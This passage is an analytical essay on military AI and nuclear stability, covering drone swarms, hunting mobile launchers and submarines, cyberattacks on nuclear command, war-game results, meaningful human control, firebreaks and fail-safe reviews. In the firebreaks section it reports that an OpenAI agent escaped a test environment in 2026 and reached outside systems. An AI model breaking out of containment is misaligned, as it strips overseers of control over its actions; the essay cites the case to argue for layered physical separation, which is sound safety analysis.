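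His point about control is the stronger half of his argument. Hruby and Miller note that large swarms may force militaries to accept full autonomy, because human operators cannot control them effectively. Coordination also lets one drone's error spread. If it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and transmits the error to the others, they may all attack buses. But a swarm is uncontrollable in a different way from a nuclear weapon. A government can control exactly when and where a nuclear bomb explodes, but it cannot control the fallout or make it spare civilians. Each explosion from a swarm is small, but it is uncertain whom it will hit. Engineers could reduce that uncertainty with better recognition, a limited area of operation or a time limit.

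It is harder to believe that drones could kill on the scale of a nuclear weapon. If half the drones failed and each of the others killed one person, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones. A single nuclear warhead can kill that many in seconds. People under drone attack can also go indoors, jam the drones or shoot at them, and the attack might last long enough for defenders to learn what works. Hruby and Miller mention a 2021 Chinese demonstration with more than 3,000 vehicles, but a display is weak evidence of how drones would perform in combat, because each drone can follow a preplanned path and no enemy opposes them.

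Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke accepted in *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* that swarms of autonomous weapons are worrying, but argued that production limits and the cost of drones keep swarms from competing with existing means of mass destruction in the near term. They thought AI in nuclear forces carried a considerably greater risk of global catastrophe.

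Part of this reply is out of date. Ukraine now makes millions of drones a year, by its own count, so the number of airframes is no longer an obvious obstacle for a country at war. But most of those drones are each flown by a person over a fairly short distance. Their makers have not solved the problem of coordinating tens of thousands of drones against a defended city, which Kallenborn's argument requires. He could fairly answer that the 1948 definition was written for future weapons and that it is easier to restrict a weapon before armies depend on it. Still, a swarm large enough to meet the definition does not yet exist. It would also be an odd replacement for a nuclear deterrent, since an opponent that might defeat it with jammers and nets would fear it less.

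### Drones and chemical or biological weapons

A drone carrying a chemical or biological agent is already a weapon of mass destruction because of the agent. The treaties cover uncrewed delivery. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of chemical weapons by any means, and the Biological Weapons Convention also bans equipment and means of delivery designed for biological agents. In 2004, United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 required every state to keep such weapons and their means of delivery, explicitly including unmanned systems, from terrorists and other private groups.

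However, the resolution covers only systems "specially designed" for the purpose, which made sense when the worry was missiles. An ordinary shop-bought drone falls outside that definition, so governments have to rely mostly on controlling the agents themselves and prosecuting people who plan to use them.

Few incidents have been recorded, and most caused little physical harm. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo acquired remote-controlled helicopters in the 1990s but crashed them, and its members carried out their 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in person. In 2015 a protester landed a drone carrying a trace of radioactive material on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office, where nobody noticed it for days. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* cites a report that North Korea might be considering using drones to spread radioactive material over South Korea in a war.

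The war in Ukraine has produced the most serious allegations. Ukraine accuses Russian forces of dropping riot-control agents from drones, which Russia denies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the convention, found the riot-control agent CS in samples that Ukraine supplied from the front, but did not say who had used it. The convention allows police to use CS against rioters but forbids its use as a method of warfare. CS is far less deadly than the agents usually associated with mass destruction, so these cases are better evidence of a weakening legal rule than of a new means of mass killing.

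Mistaken beliefs about such drones can also do damage. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq could use small drones to spread biological agents. US Air Force intelligence analysts had already disagreed with their colleagues about what the drones were for, and after the invasion inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had intended them for that use. A drone built for surveillance can look much like one built to spread biological agents. Hruby and Miller worry about a similar ambiguity in nuclear weapons that can loiter and change course, because an opponent who cannot predict what the weapons will do may assume the worst and escalate.

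## How autonomous conventional forces could endanger nuclear arsenals

Strategists call attacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons and command system counterforce. A state can prepare for such attacks, and so make a rival's nuclear weapons less reliable, without adding a warhead to its own arsenal. If it builds drones, satellites and software that can find missile launchers and destroy them with ordinary explosives, the rival has to work out how many of its nuclear weapons would survive a war. The rival may then scatter its launchers, give junior officers the authority to fire, plan to launch at the first warning or automate retaliation. These steps make the rival harder to disarm, but they also make a mistaken launch more likely.

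### Finding a launcher that moves

Missile silos do not move, so an attacker can plan against them for years. Russia, China and North Korea also carry nuclear missiles on trucks, which survive only if an attacker does not know where they are. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last known position after ten minutes, and within 60 kilometres after an hour. The area to search is π times the square of that distance, so doubling the time since the last sighting quadruples the area. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that one warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres.

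| Time since last sighting | Area where the truck could be | Warheads needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 314 sq km | More than 11 |
| 30 minutes | 2,800 sq km | More than 100 |
| 1 hour | 11,300 sq km | More than 400 |
| 4 hours | 181,000 sq km | More than 6,400 |

These are upper limits, because trucks need roads and drivers stop. Still, how often the attacker sees the truck matters far more than how sharp each image is. The truck can also keep moving while the attacking weapon is in flight. An intercontinental missile fired the moment the truck was photographed would land half an hour later.

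Commercial satellites have shortened the interval between passes, but not by enough. According to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024), a fleet of 21 SkySat camera satellites passes over a given place about six times a day, or once every four hours. The operator plans up to 30 passes a day, which would cut the average gap to 48 minutes and the search area to about 7,200 square kilometres. But the cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land only about 30% of the time.

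Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but they are expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large ones, costing at least $33 billion to design and build, could image a given area only 20–40% of the time. Raising that to 75% would have taken 88 satellites at about $1 billion each. Small radar satellites now cost $5–10 million, but each covers roughly a hundredth of the area. By that measure alone, replacing the 88 large satellites would take about 8,800 small ones, at $44–88 billion before launch costs, so the cost of coverage has fallen less than the price of a single satellite. But a large fleet would pass over each place more often and be harder to shoot down.

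No staff of analysts could study that many images in time, so the search depends on software. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* summarises a 2018 Reuters report that the American military was spending more on AI to anticipate missile launches and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. A project at the Air Force Research Laboratory aims to combine automatic target recognition with satellite tasking. A program that could recognise a possible launcher and immediately direct the next satellite to the same road would shorten the interval between observations there.

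An armed drone circling above the launcher would reduce the interval almost to zero, but it would first have to survive the enemy's air defences. Fetter and Sankaran judged that American uncrewed aircraft meant for such missions were still at an early experimental stage. Hacking the air defences might help. In 2007 Israel reportedly disrupted the link between Syria's air defence radars and their operators' screens while Israeli jets bombed an unfinished nuclear reactor. However, Syria was a fairly weak opponent, and the reactor, unlike a mobile launcher, was a fixed target.

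### Hiding from the software

A recognition program has to pick out a few launchers from many other vehicles. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that a program that mistook only 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. The ratio would be that high if there were a million other vehicles per launcher. The attacker could check each candidate again, but the real launcher could move in the meantime.

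The defender can make mobile launchers harder to find. In the 1980s Soviet designers worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked from outside like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Hundreds of cheap transmitters could imitate the radio signals of each real launcher. Researchers can also alter images slightly so that recognition programs misclassify them. An alteration that fools one program often fools others, including programs whose workings the researchers have never seen. Designers of recognition programs have developed defences, and other researchers have broken many of them, but neither side has found a method that always works.

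American forces also have to hide launchers. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) argues that countering Chinese surveillance may be crucial for the mobile missile launchers of new US Army and Marine units, whose survival is in doubt.

An attacker may also misjudge its own software. The US Air Force trained an experimental program on data from a sensor viewing a single missile from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles viewed from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time but estimated its success rate at 90%. Image recognition has improved a great deal since Defense One reported the test in 2021. But a defender has no reason to show its best decoys in peacetime, so even a very good program would encounter some of them for the first time in a war.

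The attacker's best chance may come before the launchers leave their bases. Fetter and Sankaran point out that even satellites that cannot follow a launcher all day might detect preparations to move it. An attacker who expected war would then have a reason to strike before the launchers dispersed. Knowing this, the defender would have a reason to send them out earlier, and the other side could mistake that for preparation to attack.

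### Tracking submarines

The search is much harder at sea. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres, about four-fifths of the world's ocean, while staying within range of targets in Russia. A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive detects a submarine only ten times further away. Ordinary magnetic sensors can detect a submarine with a well-suppressed magnetic field from a few hundred metres away. Quantum sensors, which use the sensitivity of single atoms or tiny circuits, might extend this to a few kilometres, or perhaps 10 kilometres at the theoretical limit.

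Fetter and Sankaran calculate that if engineers built a dependable sensor with a range of 5 kilometres, scanning the whole patrol area once a day would take 10,000 drones constantly in the air, or 100,000 under water. Watching the whole area continuously would take millions of floating sensors. A daily scan would not be enough to track a submarine, because one moving quietly at 5 knots covers about 220 kilometres in a day and could be anywhere in 155,000 square kilometres by the next scan.

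Radar satellites cannot replace the drones. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres at the surface, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to point it. A submarine travelling at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves. Gravity sensors would have a range of hundreds of metres at best.

These figures are less reassuring for countries with shorter-range missiles or less ocean to hide in. By the same calculation, about 35 aerial drones could scan a sea of one million square kilometres once a day, but they would have to fly over waters that the submarine's own navy defends. Underwater drones could also wait in a narrow strait or try to follow a submarine out of port. Fetter and Sankaran think a drone would need a nuclear reactor to match a missile submarine's speed and endurance, and the submarine could release hundreds or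 thousands of cheap magnetic decoys. Sonar can detect a noisy submarine from much further away than magnetic sensors can, so a navy with old, noisy submarines has more to fear from drones that wait and listen.

### Attacking the command system

An attacker who cannot find the weapons might try to stop the launch order from reaching them. In the 1990s the Pentagon discovered an electronic back door through which outsiders could have sent launch orders to American missile submarines. A hacker with that kind of access might be able to block a real order or send a false one.

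Just before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia disabled satellite modems made by the company Viasat, hoping to disrupt Ukrainian command, but Ukraine's forces kept fighting. More than 100 cyberattacks on satellite systems followed during the war, but none was as sophisticated. Fetter and Sankaran infer from this that such attacks may work only once, when nobody expects them. An attacker also cannot easily test one against a rival's nuclear command system in peacetime. Fetter and Sankaran therefore doubt that cyber weapons would persuade a government to start a nuclear war, though a government that had already decided to attack might use them. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, warns that hacking nuclear command, control and communications systems could cause confusion and miscalculation in a crisis.

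The layout of a network affects how tempting a target it is. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that a few large hubs make a network efficient and easy to control, but also make an attacker more confident that a single attack will disable it. Many small nodes with several routes between them are harder to disable, though more expensive. Artificial intelligence software that combines data from many sensors can keep missile warning going after some of them fail, so the loss of one satellite matters less than it did in the Cold War. But the data is combined in a small number of data centres, which become the obvious target. These hypotheses come from network theory, and there is no record of attacks on nuclear command systems to test them against.

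### What players did with a cyber weapon

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used war games with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional country in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear neighbour. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time, some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them, and some were in both positions or neither. The researchers assigned these positions at random.

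In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and then moved in. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. The teams wrote response plans, and nobody played the neighbour.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the cyber weapon, second scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
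| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and a weakness of its own | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario. In the second, 9% did, and all of them had the cyber weapon. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21% and 11% are roughly six teams and three teams. The difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance, but it would be surprising if chance alone explained why only teams with the weapon launched nuclear attacks.

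These results count against the common fear that a government expecting to lose its nuclear weapons will fire them first. Teams with only a weakness made no nuclear attacks, and many of their players said the weakness had made them more restrained. One wrote that they doubted their deterrent was real. Overconfidence was more dangerous; players tended to trust the cyber weapon and play down the weakness, even though the researchers had described both in nearly the same uncertain terms. In the second scenario, over 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. Of 43 teams whose plans described counterforce, 19 combined the cyber weapon with other kinds of attack on the neighbour's nuclear forces.

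Weakness did harm more slowly, by leading several teams to plan to delegate or automate launch authority to protect their deterrent. One team delegated authority to lower commanders and instructed them to retaliate with nuclear weapons for either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Under that order, a computer failure mistaken for hacking could start a nuclear war.

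The researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one is likely to be, and only 16% of the players claimed nuclear expertise. The two countries were also equally strong, so the games are a poor guide to how a weak state would behave against a strong one. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law, which Schneider quotes, threatens preemptive nuclear war if leaders judge a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" to be on the horizon. Leaders with such a plan might fire before they lose their weapons, even though the players did not.

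### Left of launch

"Left of launch" describes anything done to a missile before it fires, such as sabotage, cyberattack or bombing the launcher. The term comes from a timeline that runs from left to right. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in 2026, traces its first public use to a 2014 memo between American army and navy chiefs who wanted cheaper ways to defend against missiles. About five years later, a Trump administration review made attacks on launchers part of missile defence, alongside interceptors and protective measures such as hardening. Laura Grego, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability.

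Attacking a missile before launch is appealing because a missile on the ground is a slower and larger target than a warhead in space. But the defender has to act before knowing whether the missile will be launched. Crews may prepare for a test, an exercise or an attack in much the same way, and the base-rate problem in missile warning applies here because nearly all preparations end without an attack. A false alarm in a warning centre leaves time for someone to check it, but an air force that bombs a launcher because of a false prediction has already attacked another state's nuclear forces.

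AI's role in this is still unclear. The New Republic reports that the firm Rhombus Power has a $200 million US Air Force contract for software that supports strategic decisions, and also tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. Space4Peace's *Countering missile threats ‘left of launch’* quotes an official named Sandhoo, who considers it critical to process missile data quickly with a mixture of AI, language models, human intelligence and physics models. From such evidence, and from AI's part in the American campaign against Iran, The New Republic infers that AI will soon help direct strikes on nuclear forces before launch. The contracts make this plausible, but nothing the magazine cites shows that software is choosing such targets now.

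Rhombus's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and about 25,000 of them (78%) were accurate, according to The New Republic. That rate means little without knowing how hard the predictions were. Rhombus officials told critics that the software once helped calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear preparation, though it looked like it. If so, the same surveillance can prevent an attack or prompt one, depending on what leaders already intend to do with it.

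### When a conventional war reaches nuclear forces

A state might also damage a rival's nuclear forces without meaning to. Schneider uses the term "inadvertent escalation" for unplanned nuclear use that grows out of conventional fighting. China has missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. In a war over Taiwan, American forces might attack these missiles to protect ships and air bases, and Chinese leaders might think a disarming strike had begun. China might also attack American early-warning satellites to weaken regional missile defences, and American leaders might fear that China was trying to stop them from detecting a coming nuclear attack.

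Autonomous forces could destroy part of an enemy's nuclear arsenal before anyone in the attacker's government noticed. Suppose drones and software found and destroyed 50 missile trucks in a night, and one truck in ten carried a nuclear missile. The enemy would have lost five nuclear missiles by the time the attacker's leaders met the next morning. In a slower campaign, those leaders might have learned of the first nuclear loss and paused. They could forbid attacks on certain areas or types of launcher in advance, but a ban on launcher types works only if the software can tell them apart, and the defender's disguises make this harder.

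Attacks of this kind do not always lead to nuclear use. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia in lorries and destroyed bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Russia still had its silos, submarines and mobile missiles, and a state that lost a large part of its deterrent overnight would have more reason to panic.

### Whether a disarming strike is within reach

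The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warns against dismissing the danger, because American experts had underestimated the speed of military change for over a decade. It cites North Korea's hydrogen bomb and the country's success in shrinking warheads to fit on mobile missiles. These are fair examples of surprise, but they mostly come from the side that hides missiles, so they do not show that the side searching for missiles will win.

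An attacker needs to destroy almost all of a country's nuclear weapons. If the country has 100 mobile launchers and each has a 90% chance of being found and destroyed, independently of the others, about ten will survive, and the chance that none does is about one in 38,000. With only ten launchers, the chance that none survives is 35%. A small arsenal is therefore in much more danger than a large one, and its owner is the kind of insecure state most likely to accept risky automation. But the launchers' chances of survival might not be independent. A good decoy could save most of them, or a successful attack on the command system could make them all useless.

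Fetter and Sankaran think no advanced power is likely to gain a lasting ability to disarm another, because the one that falls behind will find a way to compensate. Their argument is convincing for Russia and China, at least while their submarines and decoys keep pace. It is less convincing for North Korea, and even a lead of a few years could coincide with a crisis.

A government's belief that its nuclear arsenal is vulnerable can cause harm even if a strike would fail. A 35% chance of success would probably deter any sane attacker, since failure means nuclear retaliation. But the same chance of losing its whole deterrent might lead the defender to delegate launch authority. Neither government knows the true figure, and the defender has reason to assume the worst about software it cannot inspect. Russia and China already make similar assumptions about American weapons. In a 2022 joint statement,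 they denounced American plans to combine missile defences with precise conventional weapons "for disarming strikes". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, considers AI that continuously monitors other states' nuclear forces especially destabilising.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if governments believed very advanced AI would let its owner dominate every other state, they would have an incentive to go to war to stop a rival from building it.

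A frightened government has safer options than delegation or a dead hand. Decoys, quieter submarines and extra communication links all make an attacker less confident without changing who may order a launch. In the war games, confidence in the cyber weapon led to the most dangerous plans, so Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes. An attacker would be less sure of being able to hack such networks. Schneider cautions in her later paper that a complicated network that also carries conventional military traffic may increase the risk of accidental nuclear use. Keeping the nuclear links separate would reduce that risk, but would cost more and give an attacker a clearer idea of what to hit.

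## What human control requires and whether it can be checked

Governments that want to calm such fears usually promise to keep a human in the loop. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, requires an operator to select specific targets and authorise the attack. It does not cover what the operator must know or how much time he or she gets to think. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found that governments have not made clear what they mean by "human in the loop" or related phrases such as "meaningful human control".

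### Four people in formal control

A president might have three minutes to decide and only one recommended option. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin (2025) imagines an extreme version of this case, in which a chain of software turns satellite and radar data into a high-confidence recommendation. The president is still in the loop but knows only what the software has reported, so reading the recommendation more carefully would not reveal an error in it.

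A person adds control only if they are more likely to refuse when the machine is wrong than when it is right. Suppose a president turned down 5% of launch recommendations regardless of their merits. That would stop one in twenty launches, mistaken and justified alike, and a random-number generator could do the same. A president who turned down 60% of mistaken recommendations and 5% of correct ones would be detecting errors that the software had missed.

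New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* suggests that software that estimated the damage from each option might still let the president choose more carefully than is possible today. Such software would not help the president find out whether a reported attack is real. That requires a source the program has not processed, such as a call to a radar station.

When an officer can only veto a launch, the system goes ahead unless he stops it, so he has to notice the error, decide to intervene and reach the control in time. If his communication line fails, the launch proceeds, whereas a system that needed his approval would not launch. He also has to believe that he is allowed to use the veto, and the reprimand that Stanislav Petrov reportedly received could discourage other officers from trying.

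A planner who approves a target list in peacetime has plenty of time but may be unable to tell why the software chose each target. Extra time is of little use if the program attaches no evidence for its choices. If it does attach evidence, an analyst spending 20 minutes on each of 500 targets would need about four working weeks to check them all. Checking a random tenth of the list is quicker, but if five targets were wrong, the analyst would miss all five about 59% of the time.

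Experts disagree about whether to allow such lists. Lin considers selecting targets in advance much less risky than selecting them during a war, because people can review the results. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, wants governments not to use AI-assisted software to choose nuclear targets at all. Lin's position is reasonable only for lists that someone can trace back to evidence. Kimball's rule is simpler, but it is hard to say where choosing begins. If a program spots a new bunker in a satellite image and an analyst adds it to the list, the program has arguably done most of the selecting.

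The hardest case is a leader who switches on a dead hand days before it acts. A government could claim that a human made the decision, since the leader knew and accepted the conditions for launch. But the leader decided before the relevant events happened, and may be dead or unreachable when they do. Designers could make the system switch itself off unless the leader renewed the order every few hours, but that would defeat its purpose, because it would switch off when the leader was killed or cut off, which is when it is meant to act. Putting officers at the end of the chain, as Perimeter reportedly does, restores some control because they can still judge what the loss of contact means.

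### What the person needs

Each of these people lacks at least one of five things, and a government could test its own forces for all of them.

| Requirement | Who lacks it | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The president with three minutes | Time an exercise from the first alarm, including a call to a second source |
| Independent information | The same president | Trace each report back to its sensors and look for software that the reports share |
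| Understanding of the system | The planner with the target list | Ask the planner to justify a sample of targets without using the program |
| Authority to refuse | The officer who expects punishment for a veto | Plant false alarms in exercises, and record who refuses and how superiors treat them |
| A safe default | The officer whose line goes dead, and the leader with the dead hand | Cut the links to a simulator and see whether it launches |

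Published lists overlap with this one. A 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons in general, summarised by Su and colleagues, calls for operators to understand the weapon and its surroundings, and to be able to interrupt the weapon and limit its targets, area and duration. Nikita Gryazin's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (European Leadership Network, 2026) sets a minimum for nuclear decisions, which is that leaders must know which assessments AI produced, be able to challenge the assumptions and confidence levels behind them, and have the authority and time to disregard them.

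The safe default is the riskiest requirement for some states. European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) uses "fail-safe" for safeguards that prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use even when part of a weapon or its command system breaks down. A missile that stays in its silo when its links fail meets this standard, but an enemy could then disarm the missile's owner, at least for a while, by cutting those links. A country with other forces that would survive can accept that risk more easily than one without them.

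The time available for a decision also depends on what forces a country has. Lin notes that a government without silo-based missiles would not need to launch them on warning.

### Finding where AI is already at work

A leader cannot challenge a program's assessment without knowing that a program made it. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, thinks governments can fairly easily forbid automated launch. He worries more about AI in the ordinary intelligence and weapon systems around the nuclear force. An error could pass from one of these systems to the next and reach the president looking like an established fact. Two reports might also seem to confirm each other when the same language model had summarised the evidence for both.

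He wants military and intelligence leaders, with help from companies and universities, to begin detailed studies of where AI could influence a nuclear decision. Teams acting as the enemy would try to corrupt the systems. He would also require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options, so national leaders would know what part AI had played in the advice they received.

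This would be a large job, because the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. Even 100 systems form 4,950 possible pairs, not counting the conventional systems that feed into them. The studies would also need repeating, because a software update can create a new connection or change how a program behaves. Shanahan concedes that no existing simulation captures the whole enterprise in a real crisis. The studies could therefore find dangerous connections but not prove that none remained.

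Shanahan does not specify who would make the final decision or what finding would be bad enough to keep a program out of service. His disclosure rule also needs a threshold. Lin points out that people in nuclear command institutions almost certainly write reports with word processors that suggest the next word, which is a harmless use of AI. If every report carried an AI label for that reason, leaders would soon ignore the label. A more useful label would identify the specific claim a model produced and stay with that claim as other staffs copied it.

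Lin offers a way to decide which uses deserve the most scrutiny. He considers an application less risky if:

- mistakes would do little harm
- businesses already do something similar
- people have time to review the output
- they can compare it with known facts
- the rest of the system works without it
- someone can limit the damage if it fails.

Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out does well on most of these tests, while software that recommends a nuclear response during an attack does badly on nearly all of them. Lin does not weight the tests and says they have no common scale, so they help less with uses in between, such as combining sensor data for missile warning.

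### Firebreaks

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), in the November 2026 issue of *Arms Control Today*, argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad political principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Such an agreement would have to specify which actions require a person, and ideally would also specify what information and how much time that person must have. As of July 2026, the Association knew of no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

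Kimball, who directs the association, has suggested that states build "tripwires" or "firebreaks" into their command systems to block any step towards nuclear use that a person has not approved. Kimball also suggested that programs that help with early warning have no physical connection to launch authority. A warning centre could meet this rule by having an officer read the result on one system and report it by voice to people using another. This would take slightly longer but give someone a chance to object.

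A physical gap has an advantage over an instruction to the software. Shanahan expects that enforcing prohibitions on advanced AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, will be much harder than directing them towards particular tasks. In 2026 an OpenAI agent got out of a test environment and reached outside systems. Gryazin considers this a reason for several layers of separation, though he does not think it shows that such a model could break into nuclear command.

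The gap stops a program from launching anything, but its output can still persuade the officer who reads it. Some terms in Kimball's proposal are also vague. He wants the tripwires to block unapproved "escalation", which might or might not include moving bombers to another base. The tripwires would be automated too, so someone would have to check that they worked.

### Fail-safe reviews

A government can look for faults in its own forces through fail-safe reviews, which are periodic, comprehensive examinations of its nuclear weapons and related systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* stresses that these reviews need no negotiation with anyone. According to China-US Focus, the first American review, in 1992, noted that the United States could reduce the risk of an unauthorised or inadvertent launch by putting coded control devices on its weapons at sea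 and by fitting missiles with devices to destroy them after launch.

The second suggestion, a destruct device, shows that such reviews produce hard choices as well as repairs. The device would give a president up to half an hour to undo a mistaken launch of intercontinental missiles, which Blair says nobody can do now. But an enemy who stole the codes could use it to destroy a genuine retaliatory strike in flight. Reviewers can describe this trade-off between "always" and "never", but a political leader has to decide on it.

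According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Congress used the defence act for fiscal 2022 to order another review, by an independent advisory committee, of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of an attack. In September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, by Isabelle Williams, called for a new generation of reviews. Williams thinks AI may have undermined the older reviews' assumptions that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology.

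A review informed by AI would have to establish whether anyone could corrupt a program's input data, whether a particular person was responsible for each result, and whether people could still interrupt an automated process. Gryazin wants states to repeat these checks as the technology changes. The armed forces would have to give outsiders access to some of their most secret software and accept that reviews might delay new programs. They would also have trouble finding reviewers. Williams writes that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

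The general call for reviews does not specify how often to hold them, what counts as passing, or what happens if a military rejects the findings. In War on the Rocks in 2024, Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan proposed one possible standard, a numerical ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch. Its advantage is that it covers every cause of an accident, including human ones. But nobody could confirm from experience that a force was under a very low ceiling, so reviewers would have to estimate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts. Those estimates are least reliable for learning systems, which can fail together for reasons nobody anticipated.

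Secrecy limits how far reviews can reassure other countries. If the United States fixed a dangerous fault and classified the report, Americans and Russians would both be safer, but Russian leaders would have no new reason to believe they were. The wider effort has begun outside government. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* records workshops with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and the United Kingdom, but none in Russia or North Korea.

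### Why inspectors cannot count software

Past nuclear treaties mostly limited things that satellites could photograph or inspectors could count, such as silos and, under New START, the warheads on a missile. Lin argues that limits on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable", because the work takes place indoors and an inspector would have to see the code that was actually running. Even then, a determined government could disguise what the code was for. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* also acknowledges that countries may have no way to verify that each other's weapons are under human control.

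A government could give a rival a digital fingerprint of its code, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors could then detect later changes without reading the code. But they would not learn what the program did or whether the missiles ran a different program, and every legitimate update would also change the fingerprint.

An inspector who found Lowther and McGiffin's proposed system in manual mode one day would also not know whether it was still in manual mode the next. A state would need factories and months of work to build a hundred missiles secretly, but a state with this system could break a promise of human control in seconds by switching it out of manual mode.

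Intentions can change as well. General Karakayev of Russia's missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because nobody had fully studied the technology. Su and colleagues rightly cite this as a sign of caution, but "currently" leaves room for a different answer later.

Physical arrangements are somewhat easier to check, which is another argument for Kimball's firebreaks. An inspector could confirm that a launch centre had seats for two officers and that no cable ran to it from the warning computers. But few governments would let a rival's inspectors into such a room, and technicians could lay a cable after the inspectors left.

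### What might partly replace inspection

States could regulate behaviour that other states can observe, since they can't observe each other's code. Su and colleagues point to the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. A captain could see whether the other side was following those rules without knowing anything about its computers. Gryazin suggests starting with voluntary exchanges on how each state keeps human control, advance notice of exercises with autonomous systems, and agreed ways to communicate about incidents involving AI. Officers who had explained their procedures to each other would be more likely to recognise an accident, although either side might have lied about its procedures.

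Domestic law can reach further into a nuclear force than a treaty can. A legislature can question commanders in secret, refuse to fund an automatic mode, and protect officials who report one. This works only where the legislature has real power over the armed forces. Even there, a later government can change the law, and Kimball thinks national policies that governments can alter at will are inadequate by themselves. He also wants a standing group of experts from many countries to receive regular reports from nuclear states on their use of AI. The group would depend mostly on what the states told it, but it could compare each report with the last and ask about the differences.

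Intelligence services might catch some breaches, because an automatic launch system needs designers, technicians and crews, any of whom could reveal it. Suppose 200 people know about a secret system and each has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reveals it is about 18% in a year and 86% over ten years. The true rate is unknown and is probably lower in a police state. Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter came from insiders who talked only after they retired.

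Catching every breach would matter less if nuclear forces took longer to launch. Gryazin favours slowing them in this way, which is called de-alerting. If crews had to spend hours fitting warheads to missiles, other states could worry less about what the software might do in a few minutes, and they might notice the crews at work. The usual objection is that two countries in a crisis could then race to put their missiles back on alert, each afraid of finishing second.

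### Whether an uncheckable promise is worth having

Sceptics say that a promise nobody can check restrains only honest governments, so a democracy with a free press would keep its word while a rival cheated. Lin concludes that nations should not rely on mutual agreements to give up AI in their nuclear forces. AI Frontiers also doubts that leaders have given up anything by promising to make the launch decision themselves. In China that authority belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, and authoritarian leaders are especially reluctant to hand such decisions to anyone or anything else.

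The harm from cheating depends on what the promise covers. Lin's main concern is AI that helps a state destroy its rival's nuclear forces first. His scepticism is well founded in that case, because if one side gave up software for tracking submarines and the other secretly kept it, the honest side could lose its deterrent. A secret dead hand gives its owner no comparable advantage, because it does not make the honest state's submarines easier to sink, although it could endanger everyone by starting a war by mistake. A government confident in its second strike can therefore promise human control without first proving that its rivals will do the same.

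A promise can also make a breach more expensive. Let *G* be what a government expects to gain from a secret automatic mode, *q* the chance that others discover it, and *L* the damage to the government if they do. Breaking the promise pays only if

*G* > *q* × *L*

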